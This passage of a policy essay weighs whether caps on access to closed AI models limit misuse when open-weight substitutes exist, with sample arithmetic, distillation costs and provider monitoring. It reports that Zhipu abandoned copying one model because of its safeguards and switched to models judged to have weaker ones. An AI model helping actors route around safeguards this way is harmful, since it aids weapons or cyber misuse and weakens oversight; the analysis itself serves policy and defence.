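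Cody accepts that controls on chip-making equipment have slowed China, but argues that the comparison with AI models fails because chips are heavy objects from a few manufacturers, while a model is a file that someone can send in seconds. That is true of published or stolen weights, but users of a closed model don't have the file. They depend on a service from one of a few companies, so their access is more like access to a chip factory than Cody allows.

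The June order was also an unusually weak test of whether controls can work, because it applied to one company for 18 days. Users could switch to another closed model. A cap covering all the major providers would prevent that, but not a switch to an open-weight model.

How much a cap prevents then depends on how many people switch and how good the substitute is. Suppose providers refuse 1,000 restricted requests, 80% of the people refused try an open-weight model, and it gives them a usable answer half the time. They get 400 usable answers, so the cap prevents 600. If the open-weight model is as good as the closed one, the cap prevents only 200, probably from the least determined people.

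A weapons programme would try the substitute, so the cap would mainly delay it. If open-weight models were six months behind in biology, the cap would keep each new capability from the programme for about six months. That delay could be valuable if governments used it to improve vaccines or the screening of DNA orders, but otherwise the programme would only start later.

Cost also gives some protection, mostly against small groups. At the price in the earlier billing example, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $1.5 million, before any spending on training. A state or a large company can easily pay that, but a small group probably can't and would have to wait for someone else to publish a good enough model.

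Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills supports both sides of the argument. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Fable, the best model, degraded the results so badly that Zhipu gave up on copying it. Zhipu's staff then continued the work with Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

A tight cap may also make dangerous users harder to find by pushing them to models that no provider monitors. Anthropic discovered the rocket builders in Yemen because it could see what they were working on in Claude. If they had run an open-weight model on their own server, no provider would have had a record of it. That is a reason to keep investigating suspicious accounts after the allowance runs out, and to share the findings with the authorities before the users switch models.
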